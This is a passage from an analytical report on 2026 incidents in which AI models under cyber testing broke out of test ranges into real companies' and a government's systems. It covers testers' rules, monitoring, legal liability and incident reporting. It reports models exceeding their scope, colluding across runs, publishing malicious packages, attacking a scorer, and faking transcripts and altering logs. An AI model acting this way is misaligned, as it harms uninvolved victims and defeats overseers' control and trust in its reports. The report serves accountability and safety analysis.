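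The totals differ even more. AISI's 122 runs all used the same hard challenge with the internet open. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many kinds of test, most of which probably gave the model little reason to look outside. It would be fairer to divide the number of bad runs by the number of times Anthropic ran the three scenarios that went wrong. For instance, if Anthropic ran the scenario with the matching name 1,000 times, the four bad runs would be 0.4 per cent, 94 times Anthropic's overall rate.

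The choice of model also matters. AISI ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 43 of the 122 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-scope actions came from one run, which leaves nine for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside scope | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs weren't independent of one another, so the counts don't establish that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to go out of bounds. Some models left accounts and instructions on the internet that later ones found and used, and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions relied on access that another developer's model had left behind. A single model's decision could therefore have raised the count for several runs.

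OpenAI's intrusion fits a rate per run even less well, because many models in separate runs contributed to one connected attack.

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. That sounds negligible, but it also says that testing a model before release usually takes at least thousands of simulations. Suppose the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and a developer ordered 5,000 independent runs:

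chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 = 39 per cent

The true figure should be lower, since Irregular gives only an upper limit. For outsiders, though, the total number of break-ins matters more than the rate per run, and developers are running more tests every year. The counts may also rise. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, a much broader category than break-ins during tests.

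### Where each party placed the responsibility

Anthropic described the cause as a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and listed precautions that each could have taken. It said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a promise about future work rather than an admission of sole fault, but it was useful because it left Anthropic no reason to wait for Irregular.

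In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer wants. But its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, describes two alignment problems as well as a failure of operational security. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. By then Anthropic was also considering AISI's case, in which nobody had told the models that they were offline.

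Meta blamed an outside party for the access, which its spokesperson attributed to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google said it had worked with the testing partner to adjust procedures and didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment.

Irregular accepted that human oversight on its side had let the matching name through. It argued that the case showed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. This is a fair point about the models' skill but less convincing about their behaviour, because one of Anthropic's models stopped when it identified its target as real and another carried on.

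AISI took responsibility for its own configuration but pointed out that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice. OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and unplanned messages between the models. It also promised to change how its staff handle warnings.

Blunt Rochester rejected the idea that a supplier's mistake settles the matter, and called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". In her questions, she treats Meta as responsible for knowing how its vendor's sandbox worked.

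She has a good case, because the developer decides to supply a model with its filters off and can refuse until someone has checked that the range will contain it. The vendor has to provide what it promised, but a developer that hasn't checked is relying on the vendor's word. Who must pay for the harm is a separate legal question.

The vendor, Irregular, says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. Developers' release plans presumably cause much of this time pressure, and a developer that wants thousands of complex simulations in three days can't reasonably expect its vendor to read many transcripts as well.

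### Anthropic's terms for outside testers

By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It resumed its paused outside tests on these terms, which it says it also follows itself:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
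- Before the runs begin, the tester has the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The tester confirms that the task can be solved.
- Every prompt sets out the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.
- A monitor that has been given the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

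In the invented five-country case, a monitor with both the scope and the traffic could have ended the run at the first forbidden address.

Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". This small change is sensible because the instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. The description would then be false, and a model may conclude that whatever it has found must be part of the simulation.

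These terms cover the faults in the Irregular cases well. Checking the connection before each evaluation would have been enough on its own. The terms would also have required a discussion before AISI's test. When an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope. AISI had no such monitoring in July.

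The published list omits what should happen after an accident, such as who has to tell an outside organisation and how soon. OpenAI promised in August to review its arrangements with outside testers, including notification, conditions for stopping a test, and requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

Letting the developer write the rules raises the same worry as letting it choose its testers, because it could use the rules to delay or narrow a test it doesn't want. This matters more when the tester is a government institute than when it is a vendor the developer hires. Publishing the rules lets outsiders see whether a refusal has anything to do with safety.

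### What OpenAI, AISI and Australia changed

Most of OpenAI's changes concern who makes decisions. Monitors that read the models' reasoning now feed into a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working out who may stop a test, who tells the people affected and who approves a restart.

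This means on-call staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they could let it run unless they saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what to look for.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI could then resume most of its evaluations.

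Governments have also begun to advise other testers. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, was the first to react to the Hugging Face case. Its advice of 24 July recommended isolating AI agents, logging what they do and checking outside tools before use (ASD, 2026). GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) links the advice to the OpenAI incident, which had become public only three days earlier.

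More specific guidance followed on 12 November. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) covers tests of cyber ability in which a model can run code, use credentials or reach networks, or has reduced safeguards. Under this guidance, testers should work out beforehand how a model could misuse its tools and permissions, give it short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

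Anthropic's terms set out how testers should run an evaluation, while the Australian agency's guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise one, such as chief information security officers. The guidance is a useful addition because some of the summer's mistakes were decisions that leaders should have been responsible for. At AISI, somebody needed to ask whether an old judgement about internet access still held for the newest models. At OpenAI, whoever approved the July restart needed to hear about the June alert first.

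The agency also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic relies partly on prompts for protection, but its terms add isolation and monitoring, so they are compatible with the guidance. But the guidance is advice, and a foreign vendor that ignores it breaks no agreement with Australia.

### Should a model under test have the internet?

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a criminal could do with the same model. The developer may then release the model with weak safeguards, and millions of people could have access to it. On this view, sealing a test to protect a few outsiders can put many more people at risk after the model is released.

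Realism is a strong argument for an open connection in some tests, but it doesn't apply to most of the Irregular cases. The developers' prompts had told the models that they were offline, so nobody had chosen the open connection for realism. If anything, the false statement made the tests less realistic, because the models mistook real companies for part of the test.

It does apply to AISI, which wanted its models to be able to download tools. But a model can do that without access to the whole internet. The tester can permit a short list of sites, copy the software onto the range beforehand, or provide a simulated internet.

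Partial access has its own risks. OpenAI had given its models software through an internal service instead of a direct connection, and the models got out through that service. Approved sites can also be a problem. AISI's worst case took place on GitHub, which a tester might well approve because it hosts so much software.

Monitoring can make up for some of this, but it is difficult. Irregular points out that a test of hacking skills fills the logs with hacking, so ordinary security tools flag most of what the model is supposed to do. Checking where the traffic goes is easier than judging the purpose of the model's actions, since a program only has to compare each address with the list.

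The companies and software maintainers in these cases had not consented to being tested, as a company does when it hires people to attack its defences, and some didn't know about it for months. The possible public benefit of a more realistic test is a weak reason to make an individual volunteer fend off a model that is trying to deceive them.

Realism therefore justifies internet access only when the test's purpose depends on it and someone can stop the run at once. AISI has reached much the same conclusion and now requires its staff to justify the access each time. When they grant it, they could let a model download from a site such as GitHub but block it from posting there or using any other route. That restriction would probably have stopped the attempt on the software project.

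## Legal responsibility for harm across borders

Checking a range beforehand and watching the runs can prevent accidents, but if one still happens, somebody has to pay for the harm. In the invented case with five countries, a model under test copied customer data from a company that had no part in the test. To apply real laws, suppose the developer is American, the vendor Dutch, the government institute British and the harmed company Portuguese, and the machines are in Finland.

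The Portuguese company can ask prosecutors to bring charges, sue one or more of the other parties, or ask its own government to raise the matter with another government.

### Did anyone commit a computer crime?

Liability under hacking laws generally depends on whether the accused had permission to use the computer and what they intended. Permission is easier to determine than intent here, because the British institute could authorise an attack on a simulated network, but only the Portuguese company could authorise access to its own systems.

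Intent is much harder to establish. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the main British one is the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Basic offence | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Making a computer do something in order to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised |
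| Offence involving damage | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage | Doing something to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised, and intending to impair the computer or being reckless about it |
| Computers abroad | Covered if their use affects US commerce | Covered if the accused was in the UK, and in some other cases |

A model isn't a legal person, so a court would look at the intent of the people who ran the test. They wanted the model to break into something, but not into this company.

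The American lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a developer could be liable because it may be reckless to switch off a capable model's safeguards and leave it a route to outside networks. That may well be reckless, but under the provision they rely on, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

Their two precedents are of limited use in the five-country case, because both involve software sent deliberately to other people's machines, and nobody in that case meant to send anything outside the range. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage he hadn't intended. In 2021 another court let a car owner's claim against Porsche go ahead after a remote software update caused unintended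 damage.

A prosecutor might have a stronger case arguing wilful blindness. American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if that person believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests in July 2026 after its models had seized control of an internal service, which would give a prosecutor some evidence. But the engineers had tried to repair the flaws, which looks more like misjudging a risk than avoiding the truth. The parties in the five-country case had no warning.

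British law leads to a similar result. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the basic offence probably would not cover such a case. It also identifies a possible gap for people who negligently or recklessly release a system that causes harm. The damage offence doesn't fill this gap, because the accused must know that the act is unauthorised.

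Portugal could also claim jurisdiction because the harm happened there. But the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to punish only intentional access, so Portuguese prosecutors may well face the same difficulty. An unintended break-in by a model under test therefore probably isn't a computer crime in any of these countries, unless someone saw what it was doing and deliberately let it continue.

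The executive order that created America's voluntary testing framework also directed the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers illegally. This may lead to more investigations, but it doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

### Suing for negligence

A company suing for negligence doesn't have to prove intent. It generally has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused a foreseeable loss.

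Foreseeability has become easier to show. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites a paper on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI was using when its models attacked Hugging Face. The paper came out in May 2026, and some of its authors worked at OpenAI. In its tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them (43 per cent) didn't count because the model had exploited a different flaw from the assigned one. Exploiting the wrong flaw is very different from leaving the test range, but testers should have taken it as a sign that models don't always stay within the limits of a task. Since July, a developer would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

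If the company sued the developer in California, a law in force since January 2026 would also help. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban narrow but targeted. The company would still have to prove the rest of its case, and the defendant could still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others share the blame.

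The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. Investigating a break-in and writing to customers costs money but involves no physical damage, and English and American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss. EU courts would normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, in this case Portugal. Under Portugal's civil code, people can claim compensation when someone violates their legal rights or a statute that protects their interests, so the company would probably base its claim on the laws on data and computer crime.

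| Defendant | What it did wrong, on the company's case | Where to sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | Supplied a model without its usual filters and didn't check the range | A US court, or a Portuguese one if it accepts jurisdiction | Showing a duty to a stranger; collecting on a Portuguese judgment |
| Dutch vendor | Left the connection open | Dutch courts, or Portuguese ones because the damage occurred there | The vendor may not have enough money |
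| Finnish operator | Didn't stop the suspicious traffic | Finnish or Portuguese courts | The operator had no list of authorised targets |
| British institute | Told the model that it was offline, and didn't watch the run | English courts | Limits on claims for financial loss |

A Portuguese judgment is easy to enforce in the Netherlands or Finland. The United States has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, so whether a company could collect on the judgment there would depend mostly on the law of the US state where the developer is based.

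Getting evidence is another problem. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the harm held most of the records and looked at them only after an outside event. An American statute lets a federal court order someone in its district to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit, so the company could sue in Portugal and still ask the American court for the developer's transcripts.

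New EU rules on defective products let people claim compensation for faulty software without proving negligence, but they don't help this company. They apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and only individuals can claim.

### Why the parties' contract doesn't bind the company

Any agreement between the developer and vendor that neither is responsible for harm to outsiders does not bind the Portuguese company, which never signed it. The two can only settle how to split the cost of compensation between themselves, usually through an indemnity, a promise by one party to reimburse the other for certain claims.

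Suppose the company loses €2 million and a court holds the developer and the vendor each liable for the full amount. The company collects all of it from the developer, which has more money. The vendor had promised to indemnify the developer for mistakes in the network, but only up to €500,000.

| | Vendor can pay | Vendor is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Company receives | €2 million | €2 million |
| Vendor pays the developer | €500,000 | Nothing |
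| Developer's final cost | €1.5 million | €2 million |

If the vendor were the only party liable, its bankruptcy would be the company's problem.

Contracts can still give outsiders some protection. The parties could promise to compensate anyone their test harms, and English law, for example, lets an outsider enforce such a promise if the contract provides for it. They could also promise to notify outsiders of incidents. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their own AI contracts require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and reach theirs, but a company without a contract with any of the parties can't negotiate such a clause.

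Insurance may be the quickest source of money. If the Portuguese company has a cyber policy, its insurer could pay first and then try to recover the money from the developer or vendor. Vendors often have liability insurance, though it may not cover AI systems or deliberate hacking exercises. British government departments generally don't buy insurance, because the state can absorb the loss, while American agencies usually can't promise an unlimited indemnity without Congress's approval. A developer that works with a government tester therefore can't assume the government will cover its costs.

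### The lawsuits so far

Two known lawsuits, both against OpenAI, concern break-ins during AI tests. No prosecution or settlement was publicly known by early December 2026.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first suit on 29 September in a California court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers. The claim relies on California's hacking statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" causes access to a computer, according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

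LASST therefore faces the intent problem again, and it alleges that OpenAI's staff had actual knowledge or were wilfully blind. The ban on the autonomy defence doesn't help here, because LASST has to prove knowledge. It also has to show that it lost money or property itself, even though the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. LASST says it diverted work and resources to respond to the incident. That argument could succeed, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

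California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Bonta claims that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the hack, which makes his case stronger than LASST's on this point. Nuisance law doesn't easily fit software, but California courts have stretched it before, notably against makers of lead paint.

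OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An investigator with subpoena powers thus learned of at least 53 incidents that the company had not made public. Yet Bonta complains that the company mostly sent him public material and redacted documents, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

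The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost them $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every customer the company misled, the sum could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and to change how it tests. An OpenAI spokesperson replies that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

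More suits may follow. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI in an August letter that it may have broken state and federal law. They asked it to preserve its records and stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks. Congressman Casar (2026) complained in September that OpenAI hadn't told him whether it had shared information with law enforcement, although a spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that the company was in touch with the authorities.

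Neither suit would compensate a victim abroad. Bonta's complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases, but any penalties would go to California.

### When the tester is a government

If a government institute runs the test, its state may be responsible under international law. The usual starting point is a set of articles adopted by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, which hold a state responsible for the conduct of its organs, even when officials exceed their authority or ignore instructions. The British institute is such an organ and running the model is its conduct, so Britain couldn't avoid responsibility by saying that the model acted outside the test's scope.

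Because the Dutch vendor is a private company, its mistakes count as Britain's only if Britain directed or controlled the particular conduct that caused the harm. That is unlikely if the vendor left a connection open without telling anyone.

Even if the act is attributable to Britain, Britain is responsible only if it also broke an international obligation. Governments disagree on what counts as a breach. France, for example, holds that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty just by penetrating its systems. Britain doesn't accept a separate rule of this kind. It does accept the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, but accidentally copying a company's customer list isn't coercive. Portugal would therefore have a reasonable argument on the French view but a poor one on the British view.

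Finland, the host state, owes a duty of due diligence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The *Tallinn Manual*, which experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, applies the principle to computers. Under the manual, a state that learns of a seriously harmful operation run from its territory should take feasible steps to stop it, but doesn't have to monitor all traffic to find one. Several governments doubt that this duty is binding in cyberspace.

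On this view, Finland did nothing wrong as long as it didn't know about the attack. If Portugal called during the attack and the Finnish authorities had the power to order the operator to cut the connection, they should give that order. A host state could easily prepare for such a call by keeping a list of the ranges on its territory with a contact for each, though international law probably doesn't require it.

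#### Immunity

The Portuguese company can't bring a claim under these rules itself. Portugal would have to do so, and an international court could hear the case only if both governments had accepted its jurisdiction.

If the company sued the British institute in Portugal, Britain could claim state immunity, which generally protects a government from foreign courts when it acts as a government. The exception for accidents typically covers only injury and damage to physical property in the country where the court sits, so it does not fit hacking from abroad well. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a case against Ethiopia over spyware on a man's computer in Maryland, because part of the wrongdoing had taken place abroad.

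Britain has no such immunity in its own courts, where people have been able to sue the government for negligence since the 1940s. The company's best option against the institute is therefore probably to sue in London. But prosecutors generally can't charge a British department under a statute that doesn't bind the Crown, though they could charge individual officials.

International bodies have their own protections against claims. A claim against EuroHPC would go to the EU's courts, and would fail if the hosting entity had caused the damage. Under the treaty on NATO forces, the host country compensates third parties and shares the cost with the other governments. This scheme also applies to allied headquarters, but it covers only damage in the host country. If Finland were the host, a company harmed there might be able to use the scheme, while one harmed in Portugal couldn't.

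### What an EU regulatory sandbox changes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved it to 2 August 2027. Countries can meet the requirement by setting up a sandbox together or by joining an existing one that serves their own companies equally well.

A company that enters the trial agrees on a plan with the supervising authority, which gives guidance and can suspend the trial if the risks can't be reduced. At the end, the company gets a report it can use as evidence that its product meets the Act's requirements.

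Under Article 57 of the AI Act, sandbox participants remain liable under ordinary EU and national law for harm they cause to third parties. But authorities may not fine them for breaking the Act if they follow the sandbox plan and act in good faith on the authority's guidance. This protection extends to other laws, such as data-protection law, only if the authorities responsible for those laws took an active part in supervising the trial.

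Suppose the Dutch vendor and the Finnish operator had run their test in a joint Dutch-Finnish sandbox. The Portuguese company could still sue them both. They might also lose their relief from fines, because a plan for such a test would presumably have required an isolated network, and theirs was open. A participant could argue that it had followed the plan as far as it knew, but good faith alone may not be enough, because Article 57 requires participants both to follow the plan and to act in good faith.

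This relief would matter little for most tests of advanced models. The AI Act largely excludes research and testing done before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions, so there may be no breach to fine. It also excludes work purely for defence or national security. Sandboxes are mainly useful to companies with a product nearly ready to sell.

### Who has to report an accident?

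California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers of advanced models to report certain incidents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| What to report | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same events | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
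| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

In California, a catastrophic risk means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The tests of summer 2026 fell far below this threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that no US transparency law so far would have covered such events.

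SB 53 has an exclusion for models that deceive their developer during a test designed to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. According to Casar, investigators found that agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs. OpenAI would have to report this if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company could dispute that it showed such a risk, but it couldn't rely on the exclusion.

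The AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would leave a wider gap. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes, the bill would require developers to report a loss of control only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That exemption makes sense when a model misbehaves harmlessly inside a simulation, but not when it breaks into somebody else's computer during a test.

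The EU's rules come closest to covering these accidents. They require developers to report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, sets fixed deadlines. Developers should report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. The code counts cyberattacks as cybersecurity breaches, but a developer could still argue that a small break-in isn't serious.

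None of the three laws requires the developer to notify the organisation its model attacked. European data-protection law requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, so the deadline never starts if the Portuguese company doesn't notice the breach.

### The Medicare portal

Australia found out what this gap means in September 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

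- **19 June:** An OpenAI agent, without the safeguards of the public models, is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from a health institute, then hacks into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in, after a review of old runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws.
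- **11 September:** Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **19 September:** By about now, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator know.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, but this is almost certainly an error for 18 June, the date in the United States at the time. The government said the agent had reached no personal information.

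The breach probably arose in training or testing, though not in a test of hacking skills. OpenAI found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls the system a research model. The agent's task was to find information, so a rule that covered only cyber ranges would not have applied.

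OpenAI took 83 days to notify Services Australia, 29 of them after its security team had recorded the incident. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, the code's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. But a developer that met all three deadlines would have notified officials in New York, Brussels and Sacramento, not Australia. Those officials could have alerted Australia, but none of the three laws requires them to.

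The Australian side also lost time. The inbox OpenAI used existed for security reports, but the staff who read it needed several days to confirm the flaw and longer to alert the rest of the government. Albanese called how OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, and a general inbox was clearly a poor choice for telling a government that an AI system had hacked it. A developer that also told the country's cyber agency, in this case the Australian Signals Directorate, would depend much less on one inbox. AISI did something similar at home when it briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its own accident, as Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports.

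An Australian inquiry is examining whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. Intent will be an obstacle there too, but less so than in Britain or the United States, because Australian federal law lets a court find that a company had the necessary intent if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Nobody seems to have tried this rule in a case involving an AI system. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", with legislation due in 2027 (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

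### Should whoever controls the test environment pay?

Since fault is hard to prove, some of these cases would be simpler if the party that controlled the test environment had to pay for any harm to outsiders, even if it had not been careless. American law already treats some dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, this way.

The party that controls a test's internet connection should be responsible mainly because it can prevent accidents most easily. It can check the connection in minutes, while companies across the internet can't all prepare for every test. But control is often split, as it was between Irregular and the developers. Making only the vendor pay would give developers less reason to check.

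Outsiders also gain nothing directly from the test and never agreed to the risk. A defendant may answer that the victim should have protected itself better. Irregular said that the site in its case was poorly secured, and Australia's deputy prime minister conceded that the Medicare data was not behind "a particularly high fence". Courts can reduce compensation for a victim's own carelessness, but weak security does not mean the victim consented to a break-in. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed. One of those systems belonged to a security company whose scanner installs packages to check them for malware, and it would be perverse to blame the company for doing that.

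It seems unfair to make the outsider prove what went wrong when the controller has the evidence as well. Requiring the controller to preserve the logs and hand them over would also solve this problem, and a controller that had been careful would still not be liable.

Finally, the controller can insure itself and include the premium in its prices. A large developer could do this. A small vendor might not find an insurer, and if it stopped testing, developers might release models that nobody else had examined. A public institute sells nothing, so taxpayers would bear the cost.

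These objections are mostly about which party should pay, and are much weaker as reasons for the outsider to bear the loss. Space law has a solution for activities that several countries share. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object pays for damage it causes on the ground, without proof of fault. If several states take part in the launch, the victim's state can claim the full amount from any one of them, and they divide the cost afterwards. A state whose territory or facility is used for the launch counts as a participant. Canada claimed under the convention after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over its north in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had asked for.

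A similar arrangement would suit shared testing facilities, but it would be fairer to hold the developer, the vendor and the tester liable than the host state. A host state pays under the space convention because launches are few and it knows about them, whereas Finland may never hear about a test on a private range. Each of the three would be liable for the full loss, and they could divide it among themselves by contract. The Portuguese company could then claim its €2 million from whichever of them was easiest to sue. To include government testers, states would have to waive their immunity for such claims, which they could do in the agreement that sets up the facility.

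## Inspection, audit and outside review

Even if the Portuguese company no longer had to prove carelessness, it would still have to show whose test copied its data. A court can order the parties to the test to hand over their records, but only after someone sues, and a company won't sue over a break-in it never noticed.

### Four questions about accountability

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. To see whether a party to a test is accountable, one can ask who must answer, to whom, on what evidence and with what consequences.

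Transparency requires much less, because a party only has to publish information. Anthropic was transparent in July 2026 when it described three incidents and said how many runs it had searched. But nobody could have made it publish this, checked its account against the transcripts or penalised it for leaving something out.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, the independent testing organisation, and discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside review had therefore improved the public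 record before METR reported anything.

A party can also be accountable without being transparent. For example, California's attorney general could judge OpenAI on an incident count about three times as high as the one OpenAI had published.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The most detailed outside review of the summer's incidents concerns the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July with METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last of which ended on 16 August.

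They agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark.

Under the agreement, the review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. It covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on to compromise more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

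The seven questions cover only what the models did. On 27 June, within the review period, on-call staff advised that a suspicious test didn't need to be stopped, but the reviewers had no mandate to judge that advice.

OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. The reviewers also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also barred its own researchers from using this model. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that no one could test an explanation by running the model again.

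About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, so they didn't need to steal the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had found each flag in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up that check. These findings changed the usual account of the incident, which was that the models had broken in to steal solutions.

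The reviewers also found that agents had learned to falsify their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain a command with a faked result. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the reviewers might have missed more skilful forgeries.

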